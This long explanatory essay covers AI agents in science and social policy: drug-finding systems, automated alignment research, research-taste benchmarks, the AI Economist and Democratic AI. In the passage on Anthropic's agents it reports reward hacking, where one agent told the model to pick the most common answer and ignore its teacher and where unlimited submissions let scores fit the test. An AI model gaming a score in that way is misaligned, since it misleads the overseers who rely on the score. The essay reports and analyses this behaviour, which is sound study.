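| Robin (2026) | FutureHouse's researchers chose an eye disease | The system proposed drugs and follow-up tests | Laboratory tests on cells |
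| Anthropic's agents (April 2026) | Researchers chose the problem and the score | The agents, after a hint from people | An automatic score |
| Anthropic's agents (August 2026) | Researchers chose ten failures to reduce | The agents | Public benchmarks and other tests |

*Nature* published the papers on Co-Scientist and Robin, two systems that use teams of language-model agents, on May 19, 2026. *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug* (2026) reports that Google asked Co-Scientist to find existing drugs or compounds that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia. Its agents proposed hypotheses, criticized them and ranked them in a tournament. One suggestion was KIRA6, which blocks a stress-response enzyme and had never been tested against this cancer. In the laboratory, it killed leukaemia cells at concentrations up to 18 times lower than those that harmed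 healthy cells.

Robin's task was to find treatments for dry macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. It proposed helping cells at the back of the eye clear debris, and picked ripasudil, a glaucoma drug already in use in Japan. The drug raised the cells' clearing activity to 1.89 times that of the controls. Robin then suggested measuring which genes had become more active, and the results pointed to a gene with a known link to the disease.

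Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine observed in a commentary for *Nature* that the successful hypotheses mostly recombine facts already in the literature. Recombining them can still correct a failure of human attention, because a drug and a disease may each have a large literature even if no one has considered them together. It helps less with a disease that hardly anyone has written about.

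Anthropic's agents had more freedom in their experiments. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave them an open problem about supervision, which is how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. (The weak teacher stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.) They scored each method by the *performance gap recovered*:

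PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when it trains on correct answers. The score is 0.75 if the teacher is right 60 percent of the time, the student reaches 75 percent, and the ceiling is 80 percent.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. The agents could submit answers for scoring an unlimited number of times, so part of their score may come from fitting the test. Their best method carried over to other subjects, scoring 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where the best human-tuned method scored about half as much.

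One of the agents' ideas didn't carry over to a commercial model. When Anthropic used its own training system to try it on Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) calls this idea the agents' most effective method, but the detailed account identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. Wen and colleagues suspect that they set up the trial badly, and that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they were developed on.

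The agents explored ideas that their human colleagues would have dropped. Several agents succeeded in directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail, and the researchers found a few of the methods "alien". One of these methods discards training examples if the weak teacher's label doesn't fit the way the strong model groups similar texts. It scored 0.75. Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments could make up for a lack of intuition about which ones will work.

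However, the variety depended on people, who had given each agent a different vague suggestion to start with, such as using tools for looking inside models or changing the weight of the training examples. Without these suggestions, the agents soon converged on a few ideas, mostly versions of having the model train on its own answers. Wen and colleagues measured the variety with entropy, as McGrath's team had done for chess openings. Nine agents working on nine kinds of method would score 3.17 bits, while six on one kind and three on another would score 0.92. The clustering that Moon and colleagues found in uses for a brick evidently also affects research, and here it reduced progress. The agents without suggestions improved less than the others, though they still reached nearly three times the human score.

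The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually right, and told the strong model to pick that answer and ignore its teacher. Unlike the agents, which had only the score, Wen and colleagues knew what it was meant to measure, so they were able to detect and disqualify such entries.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a follow-up in which agents worked on ten known failures of language models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents trained small open models to do better on public benchmarks for each failure. Their best methods beat ideas from experienced researchers, and the improvements held up both in a separate audit using long conversations and on a model 4.5 times as large. This is stronger evidence than the April result provided that agents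 can find methods that work beyond the original benchmarks. But each failure was on the agents' list because people had already noticed it and built a test for it.

### Whether models can judge what is worth studying

Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but measures only the last two. A model receives one of eight problems in AI research and decides which experiments to run, while a separate program does the coding. The score is the amount of computing the best human expert needs to reach a result, divided by the amount the model needs to reach the same result. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, so it needed about 43 percent as much computing as the expert. The uncertainty is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but the model does better than the expert even at the low end. When someone else supplies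 the problem, the best models now seem to choose experiments at least as well as people do.

Choosing the problem is harder to score, because the results may take years and people disagree about their value. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, uses expert opinion instead. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research and asked ten researchers in the field to rate them from 1 to 5. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The test has 92 pairs of proposals, and a model has to pick the proposal in each pair that a researcher preferred.

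The researchers initially agreed with each other 53 percent of the time, hardly more than chance. Baig and colleagues kept only ratings that a researcher had revised after discussion and felt strongly confident about, and only pairs whose ratings differed by at least two points. They estimate that another researcher would agree on the remaining pairs 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, and the other models were close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Because there were so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

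These scores could mean that the models have poor judgment, or that they have reasonable judgment that differs from the researchers'. A model choosing at random would get about 50 percent, but so would one that consistently cared about something unrelated to the researchers' preferences. Some of the results point to a difference in criteria. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 got 69 percent right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If its overall score was 60 percent, it must have been right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question, which is much worse than guessing. The models apparently gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, even though the instructions had told them not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17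 percentage points.

The human disagreements were also partly about values. In recordings of the discussions, 23 percent of disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings. Another 21 percent came from weighing importance, novelty and practicality differently, and 17 percent came from misreading the proposal. More information could settle the factual disagreements and the misreadings, but not necessarily the disagreements about how to weigh those qualities.

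A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that neither side had enough time to form a considered opinion. The objection holds for the people, who had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. Their answers may therefore reflect first impressions more than settled views, and habits of attention are likely to matter most in first impressions.

Raising the score would not necessarily help with neglected problems either. A model with a perfect score, much like the network trained on radiologists' grades, would reproduce the researchers' preferences, including any tendency to overlook a good proposal on an unfashionable subject. To find out whether an unusual ranking is a mistake or an insight, someone would have to carry out proposals that the model ranked higher than the experts did.

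### What agents do without a task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave agents no goal. The agents had a lasting memory and received their own earlier output as input, so they could keep going indefinitely. In 18 runs with six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, the agents settled into three patterns. Some carried out long projects, some investigated how their own thinking worked, and others developed theories about their own nature.

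Two of these patterns are about the agents themselves. This focus may well come from text, since people have written a great deal of fiction and philosophy about machines that wonder what they are, and a model with no other instructions could easily produce more of the same. But the behaviour also depended strongly on the model, and some models followed the same pattern in every run, though each had only about three runs (18 runs across six models). The companies' training texts probably overlap a lot, so differences in later tuning more likely explain the differences between models.

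An experiment on finished commercial models can't separate these causes, because the models differ in their training text, their tuning and much else. A better test would run the same setup on models that differ only in their training text. Even when an agent has no task, its training still determines which continuation is most likely, so withholding a task doesn't free it from any patterns it has inherited.

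## Social policy learned from outcomes, and why outcomes teach less there

Agents that do AI research can test an idea within hours and start again if it fails. A government that changes its income tax waits years for the results, and it can't run those years again under the old rates. Two teams have nevertheless trained programs to design economic rules from outcomes on a much smaller scale, one using a simulated economy and the other using a game that people played for money.

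### Tax rates from a simulated economy

The AI Economist, a program from the software company Salesforce, learned to set income taxes in a simple video-game world (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, *The AI Economist*, 2022). Four or ten artificial agents collect wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. Some agents earn more per house than others. Each run lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year, a separate neural network, the planner, sets a tax rate for each income bracket, and the revenue goes back to the agents in equal shares.

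The planner and the agents all learn by reinforcement learning. An agent's reward is the rise in its utility, *u*:

*u* = (*C*^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − *L*

Here *C* is the number of coins it holds, *L* is the labour it has done, and η sets how quickly extra coins lose their value to it. The planner's reward is the rise in

social welfare = equality × productivity

Productivity is the agents' total income before tax, and equality is 1 when they all have the same number of coins. If the agents earn 1,000 coins and equality is 0.5, the score is 500. A tax that cuts earnings to 900 but raises equality to 0.6 scores 540, so training favours the tax. The team also trained planners on a second objective, an average of the agents' utilities that gives more weight to agents with low incomes.

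Zheng and colleagues compared the results with a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates the best tax rates from the distribution of incomes and their *elasticity*, or how strongly incomes respond to tax. In a simple economy that satisfied the formula's assumptions, the planner learned almost the same rates. In the video-game world with four agents, it beat the formula by 8 percent on the weighted average and by 12 percent on equality times productivity. With ten agents, the gains were 2 and 8.6 percent. The comparison was reasonably fair because the team gave the formula whichever elasticity worked best.

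In the four-agent world, the planner's winning tax schedule set its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest on the brackets just above and below, according to the study's preprint (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021). Unlike this schedule, the standard ones in the comparison either rise or fall with income. The planner could also account for an effect that Saez's formula leaves out. When the tax on high incomes went up, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone, and the agents who sold them earned less.

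The agents also learned to earn a lot in some years and little in others, so that more of their income fell into low-tax brackets. Nobody had programmed this behaviour, and Zheng and colleagues note that economists had mostly studied tax evasion instead. The agents never evaded tax, because the simulation gave them no way to hide income.

People had chosen the objective, and the choice matters even for comparing existing taxes. Saez's formula always beat a simplified version of the US federal income tax on the weighted average of utilities, but often lost to it on equality times productivity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accepts that the planner finds schedules that Saez's formula doesn't, but points out that their ranking depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on people not behaving in ways the simulation leaves out.

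Voters might also reject the rates. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review by members of both teams, describes a plan from the study with rates above 50 percent at every income and up to 80 percent for low earners. This plan doesn't match the four-agent schedule, so it probably comes from one of the study's other economies. Zheng and colleagues say their conclusions are not meant for the real world. A follow-up on pandemic policy, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), also declines to endorse its policies for actual use.

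For neglected problems, what the simulated world contains matters more than how realistically it models taxes. Its agents cannot fall ill, grow old or have children. Training could lead the planner to unusual tax rates, but not to problems the simulation leaves out, such as damp in a school.

### A sharing rule that people voted for

The DeepMind project Democratic AI let people judge the results. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) used a game in which four players receive coins in each of ten rounds. One player always gets 10 coins. The other three get equal amounts, which are also 10 in some games and smaller in the rest. Each player decides how many coins to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60 percent, and a rule then divides it among the players.

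Suppose one player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while three others have 2 coins each and contribute everything. The fund then holds 11 coins, which grow to 17.6. The table shows how three familiar rules would divide the fund, and how the rule the AI eventually designed performed against each in a vote.

| Rule | Rich player receives | Each poor player receives | Votes for the AI's rule against it |
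|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian (equal shares) | 4.4 | 4.4 | 513 of 776 (66.2%) |
| Libertarian (in proportion to coins contributed) | 8.0 | 3.2 | 450 of 740 (60.8%) |
| Liberal egalitarian (in proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed) | 2.5 | 5.0 | 951 of 1,744 (54.5%) |

Each rule has a weakness. With equal shares, a player who contributes a coin gets back only 0.4 coins, so contributions fall. The libertarian rule preserves the initial inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the rich player in the example contributes 5 coins and gets back 2.5. In the experiments, rich players contributed less under this rule when the other players were poorer.

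Training a program on live players would have taken too long and cost too much. Koster and colleagues instead used about 4,000 sets of data from earlier games to train neural networks that imitated human players. In those games, people's votes had depended most on their payouts relative to the coins they started with, so the researchers made the virtual players vote on that basis. The team then used reinforcement learning to search for the rule that won the most virtual votes.

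Finally, the team tested the rule on new people, recruited online in the UK and the US. The three main experiments had 4,776 participants. Each player in the voting experiments tried two rules and voted on which to use for a further paid game. The AI's rule won overall against each of the other three rules, but when starting wealth was most unequal, it got 47.4 percent of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule and had no reliable advantage.

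The AI's rule mostly rewards players for the fraction of their coins they contribute, but it returns almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half. Both ideas were familiar, but no other rule tested combined them. The team also trained 61 former players for about an hour to divide the fund and paid them £2 for each vote they won. New players preferred the AI's rule to these human referees by 62.4 percent to 37.6 percent. The referees had given too little to poor players who contributed generously, so the program had learned to respond to something that people underweighted.

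Koster and colleagues argue that voting saves researchers from choosing an objective for each problem. This is partly true, because nobody told the program how to trade equality against productivity. But the researchers chose the game, the voters and majority rule, and the players could choose only between ways of dividing coins. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a later version that starts from a random rule and improves it over about seven rounds of human play, without rival rules from researchers. It still uses the same game. A majority can also outvote a minority, and people outside the game have no vote.

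### Why countries can't learn as AlphaGo Zero did

If each of the world's roughly 195 countries tried a new policy every five years, they would produce 39 results a year. They would need about 126,000 years to match the 4.9 million games AlphaGo Zero played in three days.

These few results would also be noisy. To compare two groups of countries, a researcher can estimate the number needed in each group with the formula

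*n* ≈ 16σ² / δ²

where δ is the size of the effect and σ is how much countries vary for other reasons. The 16 comes from two common standards, an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. Suppose a policy raises economic growth by 0.5 percentage points, and growth varies between countries by 2 points. The formula gives 16 × 4 / 0.25, or 256 countries in each group, which is more than exist. If the policy raised growth by 2 points, 16 in each group would be enough. Outcomes can therefore reveal large effects much more easily than modest ones, although many useful policies have modest effects.

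Researchers can run more trials by using smaller units, such as towns, schools or households. This works for policies like a new reading programme, but a trial in one town can't show what happens when a whole country changes its interest rates or trade rules. And even 512 countries wouldn't be separate experiments, because they trade with each other and copy each other's policies.

A Go program can also return to a position and try another move. A country can never observe what would have happened under the policy it didn't choose. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, treat this as a problem of missing data, and explain why collecting more data of the same kind doesn't solve it. For example, suppose that 30 percent of unemployed people join a training scheme, and 60 percent of those who join find work. The share who would have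 found work if everyone had joined is

0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × γ

where γ is the success rate that the others would have had. Nobody observed γ, so it could be anything from 0 to 1, and the answer could be anything from 18 to 88 percent. Records on ten times as many people would leave the range unchanged. Assuming that the others would have done equally well gives exactly 60 percent, but people who choose to join may be more motivated or more employable than those who don't.

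Randomly assigning people to the scheme would largely solve this if they all complied and stayed in the study. Otherwise, much of the data can be missing. Dominitz and Manski cite a May 2024 US election poll with a response rate below 1.4 percent, in which 54.4 percent of respondents supported Donald Trump. Without assumptions about the people who didn't respond, his true support could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 99.4 percent. Neglected people may be especially likely to be missing from the data if the institutions that overlook their problems also fail to record them.

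The logical part of this argument applies to any intelligence. Dominitz and Manski also doubt that current AI will be better than people at finding believable assumptions about missing data. Their doubt is less well supported, because it rests mostly on published machine-learning methods, which tend to assume that missing cases resemble the observed ones, rather than on tests of what the models can do. They also accept that other kinds of data can help, such as official records of the incomes that people left out of a survey. An AI system that chose its own measurements might look for such data.

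Where data exist, causes are hard to separate. A town may hire more doctors because its people are ill, which makes doctors look harmful. People also change their behaviour in response to a policy, so past data can be a poor guide to its effects. Economists call this the Lucas critique. The AI Economist found both problems in its own simulation, where every transaction was recorded. A standard analysis of incomes and taxes put the elasticity of income at about 0.87, but Saez's tax formula worked best with a value of about 3, largely because the agents' incomes depended on one another.

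Learning from outcomes also requires people to agree on how to score them. The rules of Go determine who won, but a tax can raise growth, increase inequality and improve health at once, and voters will disagree about whether it succeeded.

### How well anyone can predict a life

If outcomes depended mainly on things that researchers already record, learning from them would be easier. In the Fragile Families Challenge, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, tested this on American children born around 2000. They gave 160 teams 12,942 pieces of information about each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and a parent's loss of a job. The score was

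*R*² = 1 − Σ(*y* − ŷ)² / Σ(*y* − ȳ)²

where *y* is the real outcome, ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the average outcome in the training data. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the average for everyone scores 0.

The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They did only slightly better than a simple model that used three facts about the mother and one earlier measure of the outcome. The entries' predictions were also closer to each other than to the actual outcomes, which suggests that the same limit applied to all the methods.

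To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They divide the average squared error into two parts:

error = variation among people with identical records + mistakes in estimating the average for such people

More families in the dataset would reduce only the second part. The interviews gave examples of the first part. One girl's father died after the last survey, her mother became depressed, and her grades fell. One boy did badly in the term that counted because he was attending school online from the basement and playing video games there. Another girl did better than the model predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour used to get her ready for school each morning. The survey could have asked about neighbours, but its designers hadn't thought to, or hadn't had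 room. Lundberg and colleagues found no short list of extra questions that would have solved the problem.

A newer contest had far more data. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict*, asked researchers to predict which Dutch adults would have a child within three years. Some used official records covering about 6 million people, and others used a survey of 1,382. Both groups' scores combine two rates:

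F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of predicted parents who had a child, and recall is the share of actual parents whom the model identified. The best survey model had a precision of 91 percent and a recall of 66 percent, which combine to an F1 score of 0.76. The best model using the official records scored 0.59, and a language model tuned on those records scored 0.57. Parenthood was more common in the survey sample, which makes a high score easier to reach, but the best survey model also had smaller errors than the best records model when both predicted the same people.

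The survey had asked people whether they intended to have children. Their answers alone gave an F1 of 0.64, and the best survey models did much worse without them. As with knee pain, asking people directly provided information that a large amount of official data lacked. Sivak and colleagues also estimated that chance in conception and pregnancy limits the best possible score for the survey to between 0.86 and 0.94, so this kind of chance explains only part of the gap.

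Some outcomes may be easier to predict. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that models using essays by people born in Britain in 1958 could predict their cognitive abilities and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments. Changes in ability and schooling are probably more gradual than an eviction. According to the study, its results may not apply to today's pupils.

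Researchers can measure a policy's average effect on thousands of people even when they can't predict what will happen to any one of them. But unpredictable lives make σ larger, which increases the number of trials needed. They also make it harder for a model to detect that something unusual is happening to a particular family.

### Rewards for forecasting events

Another way to learn about society from outcomes is to train language models to forecast events. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) is an early example, and Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, extended the training to the search for evidence. They used more than 2,100 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. Their model looks for information on the web, with filters to remove anything published after a question's cutoff date, and then gives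 a probability. The reward is based on the Brier score:

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80 percent has a penalty of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. In the long run, a model does best by giving the true probability.

On 265 questions, the trained model had an average penalty of 0.254. The larger Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced with stronger models, had 0.256 and cost about twenty times as much to run. The difference in accuracy is tiny, so the cost saving is more impressive. The trained model's lead was widest on questions the betting market had left undecided.

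Training on prediction-market questions rewards a model according to what happens, so the model learns to give weight to whatever evidence turns out to matter, including evidence that most commentators ignore. But every question exists because someone thought the event worth betting on and could define it precisely enough to settle the bets. "Will more than 500 children in this district fall ill because of damp this winter?" would be a good training question, but someone would have to write it and someone would have to count the cases.

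A forecast also doesn't show what a policy would do. For example, a model could become excellent at predicting whether a parliament will pass a housing law without learning whether the law will reduce damp in homes.

### Whether simulated people can supply the missing trials

If real societies provide too few trials, language models might supply more by playing the citizens. *LLM Economist* (2025) does this for taxes. One language model acts as the planner, starting from current US tax rates and proposing changes, while others act as workers with different characters. The planner's taxes produced about as much social welfare as taxes set by Saez's formula. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that a language model setting taxes in another simulation increased equality without much loss of productivity. Both systems optimize for goals that economists had already defined.

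Such simulations can run as often as their users can afford, but repetition removes only one kind of error:

expected squared error = bias² + σ² / *n*

Suppose a tax rise would cut the average working week by four hours, but simulated workers cut theirs by one hour on average, with a standard deviation of five hours. The estimate is then biased by three hours, and its expected squared error is 9.25 with 100 simulated workers and 9.00003 with a million. Adding workers makes the estimate more precise but does not reduce the bias. Dominitz and Manski make the same point about synthetic data generally, since the results always depend on the assumptions used to generate the data.

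Democratic AI is the best evidence that simulated people can stand in for real ones in designing policy. Its virtual players had learned from thousands of human games, and the rule they helped to design won votes from new people. Learning from human games mattered, because when Koster and colleagues replaced these players with "rational" ones trained only to maximize their own winnings, the resulting rule gave most of the fund to the poorer players. Real players with more coins soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off, and 57.2 percent of 736 people preferred the original rule.

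The virtual players had learned from people playing almost exactly the same game. A language model asked to play a warehouse worker under an entirely new tax can draw only on what people have written about work, tax and warehouses. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that imitation can be quite poor in situations outside the training data. It can also miss sudden shifts in group behaviour, such as when enough people own telephones that everyone else wants one.

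Researchers could check a simulation against policies that governments have already tried. But a language model may have read about the results, so it could reproduce a famous success or failure without being able to predict a new one. Forecasting researchers filter out later information for this reason, but this is much harder to do with a model's training text.

The risk is greatest for neglected problems. Simulated citizens will readily complain about traffic and rents because people have written a lot about them. Simulated citizens may also be less varied than real ones, just as language models give less varied answers than people when asked to list uses for a brick. The AI Economist's agents, which learned from rewards and not from text, produced a form of tax avoidance that nobody had programmed, which was possible because the simulation included income, tax years and tax brackets.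 If a simulated town has no damp school, and few people have written about such schools, language-model citizens are unlikely to reveal the problem, however long the simulation runs.

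## New ways to reach a goal compared with new goals

The AI Economist found an unfamiliar tax schedule and Democratic AI found a popular way to share coins. Both were new ways to reach goals that people had already chosen. Neglected problems may also need new goals, such as a new question or standard of success, because people rarely set goals for problems they haven't noticed.

### Five kinds of novelty

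Two categories are too coarse for comparing the eight cases. Suppose that a town council asks an AI system to reduce traffic delays. The system could come back with

- *a new answer*, such as better timings for the traffic lights
- *a new strategy*, such as having schools start at different times
- *a new concept*, such as a category for car trips that people make only because two buses don't connect
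- *a new question*, such as why so few children walk to school
- *a new standard of success*, such as judging a street by how safely a child can cross it.

The first three are new ways to reach a goal. A new standard of success is the clearest example of a new goal, because the council would have to change what it wanted. A new question could be either, since the system might raise it only as a step towards shorter delays.

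| Case | Furthest step reached | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Go and chess programs | New concept | Unfamiliar plans for winning |
| AlphaFold | New answer | Biologists had set the question and the pass mark |
| Mathematics and code | New strategy | Unexpected arguments about famous problems |
| Genome models and the enzyme search | New concept, perhaps a new question | Undescribed system, vague request |
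| Telescopes and satellites | New answer | More objects of known types, and a corrected map |
| Patients' pain and animal calls | New concept, still unnamed | Signs of knee pain that the grades lack |
| Agents that choose their own tasks | New question | Self-made exercises, fixed rule for choosing |
| Social policy | New strategy | Unfamiliar rules for goals people chose |

Some of these placements are debatable. For example, chess would drop to "new strategy" if AlphaZero only used familiar ideas at unfamiliar moments. None of the cases clearly reaches a new standard of success. The agents that Szeider left without a task chose their own projects, but much of what they chose resembled what people have long written about thinking machines.

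### A test for new ends

A simple test for telling a new method from a new goal is whether the finding is a better answer to a question the designers had already asked. AlphaGo Zero's new corner sequences are clearly new methods, because its designers had asked which moves make a win most likely, and the sequences are better answers to that question even if they look odd to a professional.

It is unclear whether Claude pursued a new goal when it noticed the repeats beside a phage enzyme. Anthropic's team had asked for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, and the ART system is one, so the discovery could count as a better answer to that request. But "interesting" is so broad that almost any discovery about these enzymes would count as an answer. If the request had been to find something important, no discovery could count as a new goal.

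A stricter version of the test is whether the designers could have written down in advance how to score the answers, as they did for Go. In the enzyme search, they suggested looking for partner genes, and a score based on that suggestion would have given no credit for finding the repeats. The agent supplied part of the standard itself by treating the repeats as worth reporting, so its goal was slightly new, though it probably borrowed much of that part of the standard from writing about CRISPR.

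### What theories of creativity add

In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguishes three forms of creativity and argues that AI can model all of them. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity searches within an established style of thinking (a "conceptual space"). Transformational creativity changes the space itself, which makes previously unthinkable ideas possible, as Boden writes in *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), an essay for the National Humanities Center. AlphaZero explores the space of chess more thoroughly than any person, but it can't change the rules.

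People can transform how they think about a problem without changing their goal, though. In the sixteenth century, algebraists began to solve cubic equations using square roots of negative numbers, which had seemed impossible. This transformed mathematics, but solving cubic equations was an old goal. A council that started to judge its streets by children's safety would have a new goal without thinking anything previously unthinkable. So a system could be very creative in Boden's sense and never raise a neglected problem.

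The psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi studied the choice of problems more directly. Keith Sawyer, in *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*, describes how 31 art students each had an hour to draw a still life from any of 27 objects. About half quickly picked some objects and developed a drawing they seemed to have had in mind from the start. The others handled the objects, rearranged them, switched materials and started again, some for as long as 50 minutes. Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi called this second approach *problem finding*.

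Art critics rated the problem finders' drawings as more original and more attractive. The researchers interviewed 27 of the students five years after they graduated and found that the problem finders had been more successful, on measures such as gallery shows and sales. Of the 11 students who had done the least problem finding, eight had left art. *Problem finding in art*, from the Dutch arts university HKU, says instead that the judges were five professors and that the researchers traced all 31 students. It adds that a 1985 study by Moore found the same pattern among school-age writers.

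Csikszentmihalyi thought that formulating problems "seems to be a faculty of a different order" from reasoning. The study only modestly supports this idea. The students who explored the most may also have cared the most about art, which would help explain why they stayed in it, and all of the students were carrying out a task someone else had set. In tests of AI research agents, models did well at choosing experiments and poorly at choosing between proposals. These results also fit the idea, but the tests differ in how they measure success as well.

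### Whether ends are only larger means

The distinction may be less sharp than the table suggests, because a means to one goal can itself be a goal with its own means. To win, a chess program has to protect its king, and to do that it may have to block a particular line of attack, though nobody programmed either of these smaller goals. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) points out that researchers use the word "goal" both for maximizing total reward and for accomplishments such as grasping a spoon.

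Answers also make new questions possible. The Riemann hypothesis is about a function of complex numbers, which include the square roots of negative numbers. Nobody could have proposed it before algebraists' work on cubic equations led to those numbers. Geraint Wiggins, commenting on Boden's theory for the National Humanities Center (2010), argues that by representing itself, a creative system can move from exploring a conceptual space to transforming it. Changing the conceptual space might then be another kind of search.

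David Silver, Richard Sutton and two colleagues took this idea furthest in their 2021 paper "Reward is enough". As *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) quotes it, their hypothesis is that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximization of reward". Noticing a neglected problem could be one of those abilities. Suppose a system is rewarded for the health of all the children in the town. It might look into why absences peak every winter, measure the humidity in the primary school and find the damp. It would then have found a better way to make children healthier, though nobody had given it the goal of drying out the school. If this works, we may not need AI to have new goals to find such problems, as long as someone chooses a broad enough goal for it.

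This is a good argument, and it shows that whether something is a means or an end depends on which goal we start from. But the argument relies heavily on the choice of reward. If the council rewards only shorter traffic delays, or if nobody records the children's illnesses, the damp has no effect on what the system learns.

Critics also doubt that a reward can express everything people want. *Reward is not enough* (2022) replies that maximizing reward has proved powerful only in a limited class of applications, and cites research showing that the usual kind of reward function can't always capture a desirable task. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies one reason, which is that a single number can't encode goals that are incomparable or incommensurable. Suppose that the reward is

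*r* = *g* + 10*h*

where *g* is economic growth and *h* is children's health. The system will then give up a unit of health whenever it gains more than ten units of growth. A council could replace the 10 with a million, but enough growth would still outweigh any loss of health. People who think that no amount of growth makes up for a sick child can't express their view this way. A system with this reward might find new ways to improve children's health, but nothing in its training would lead it to conclude that the exchange rate was wrong. That conclusion would be a new standard of success.

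### Conjectures posed by programs

Mathematics offers direct evidence on whether machines can pose good questions, because a conjecture is a precise question and publications show who later worked on it. Terence Tao argues in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that proofs, now scarce, will become abundant. Good conjectures would then be scarcer than proofs, which makes it more urgent to know whether machines can pose them.

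Most of AI's successes in mathematics don't show whether it can set new goals, since people had posed the problems. Root.cz's *OpenAI publikuje 722 článků týkajících se nevyřešených matematických problémů* reports that OpenAI's large release of results came from giving a model 4,000 unsolved problems. The system FAR chooses what to work on, but from questions in published papers. According to Techno-Science's *This AI combs through thousands of articles*, FAR extracted 6,453 possible open problems in one trial and ended with 77 results that it judged worth mathematicians' attention.

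TxGraffiti, a program that has posed conjectures since 2016, has a longer record. It works on graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. It searches a table of the numerical properties of several hundred graphs for inequalities that hold for all of them. Early versions ranked these only by *sharpness*, the number of graphs for which the two sides are equal. *In Reverie Together* (Davila, Brimkov and Pepper, 2025) lists nine of the program's conjectures that mathematicians later proved. These proofs show that mathematicians found the conjectures worth pursuing, but Davila created the program, and Davila or Brimkov is the first author of the work behind five of the nine. Mathematicians also filtered the program's hundreds of conjectures.

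Davila and colleagues also presented four conjectures that had resisted every attempt. Other people settled two of them in the summer of 2026.

One TxGraffiti conjecture, from 2017, is that in a connected graph with at most three lines at each point, the *zero forcing number*, *Z*, is never more than the *independence number*, α, plus 1, apart from one small exception. The independence number is the size of the largest set of points with no line between any two of them. The zero forcing number is the smallest number of points that must start blue for the whole graph to turn blue, when a blue point can pass on its colour only if exactly one of its neighbours is still white. Mathematicians had proved the conjecture for some types of graph. Fischer (2026), in *A counterexample to the zero forcing versus independence conjecture*, disproved it with a graph of 24 points, found with help from Claude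 Opus 5, in which α is 9 and *Z* is 11.

The other conjecture dates from 2016 and gives a minimum for the independence number:

α ≥ (*a* + *R*) / Δ

Here Δ is the largest number of lines at any point, and *a* (the annihilation number) and *R* (the residue) are easy to compute from the number of lines at each point. Gupta (2026), in *An annihilation-number Caro-Wei bound*, proved that the formula holds for every connected graph with at least three points, and Kadrawi and Levit proved it independently. But mathematicians already knew that α is at least *R*, and Gupta showed that the new formula never gives a better bound than *R* when Δ is 3 or more. For example, in a star with three points around a centre, *a*, *R* and Δ are all 3. The formula gives a lower bound of 2 for α, while *R* gives 3, which is the true value.

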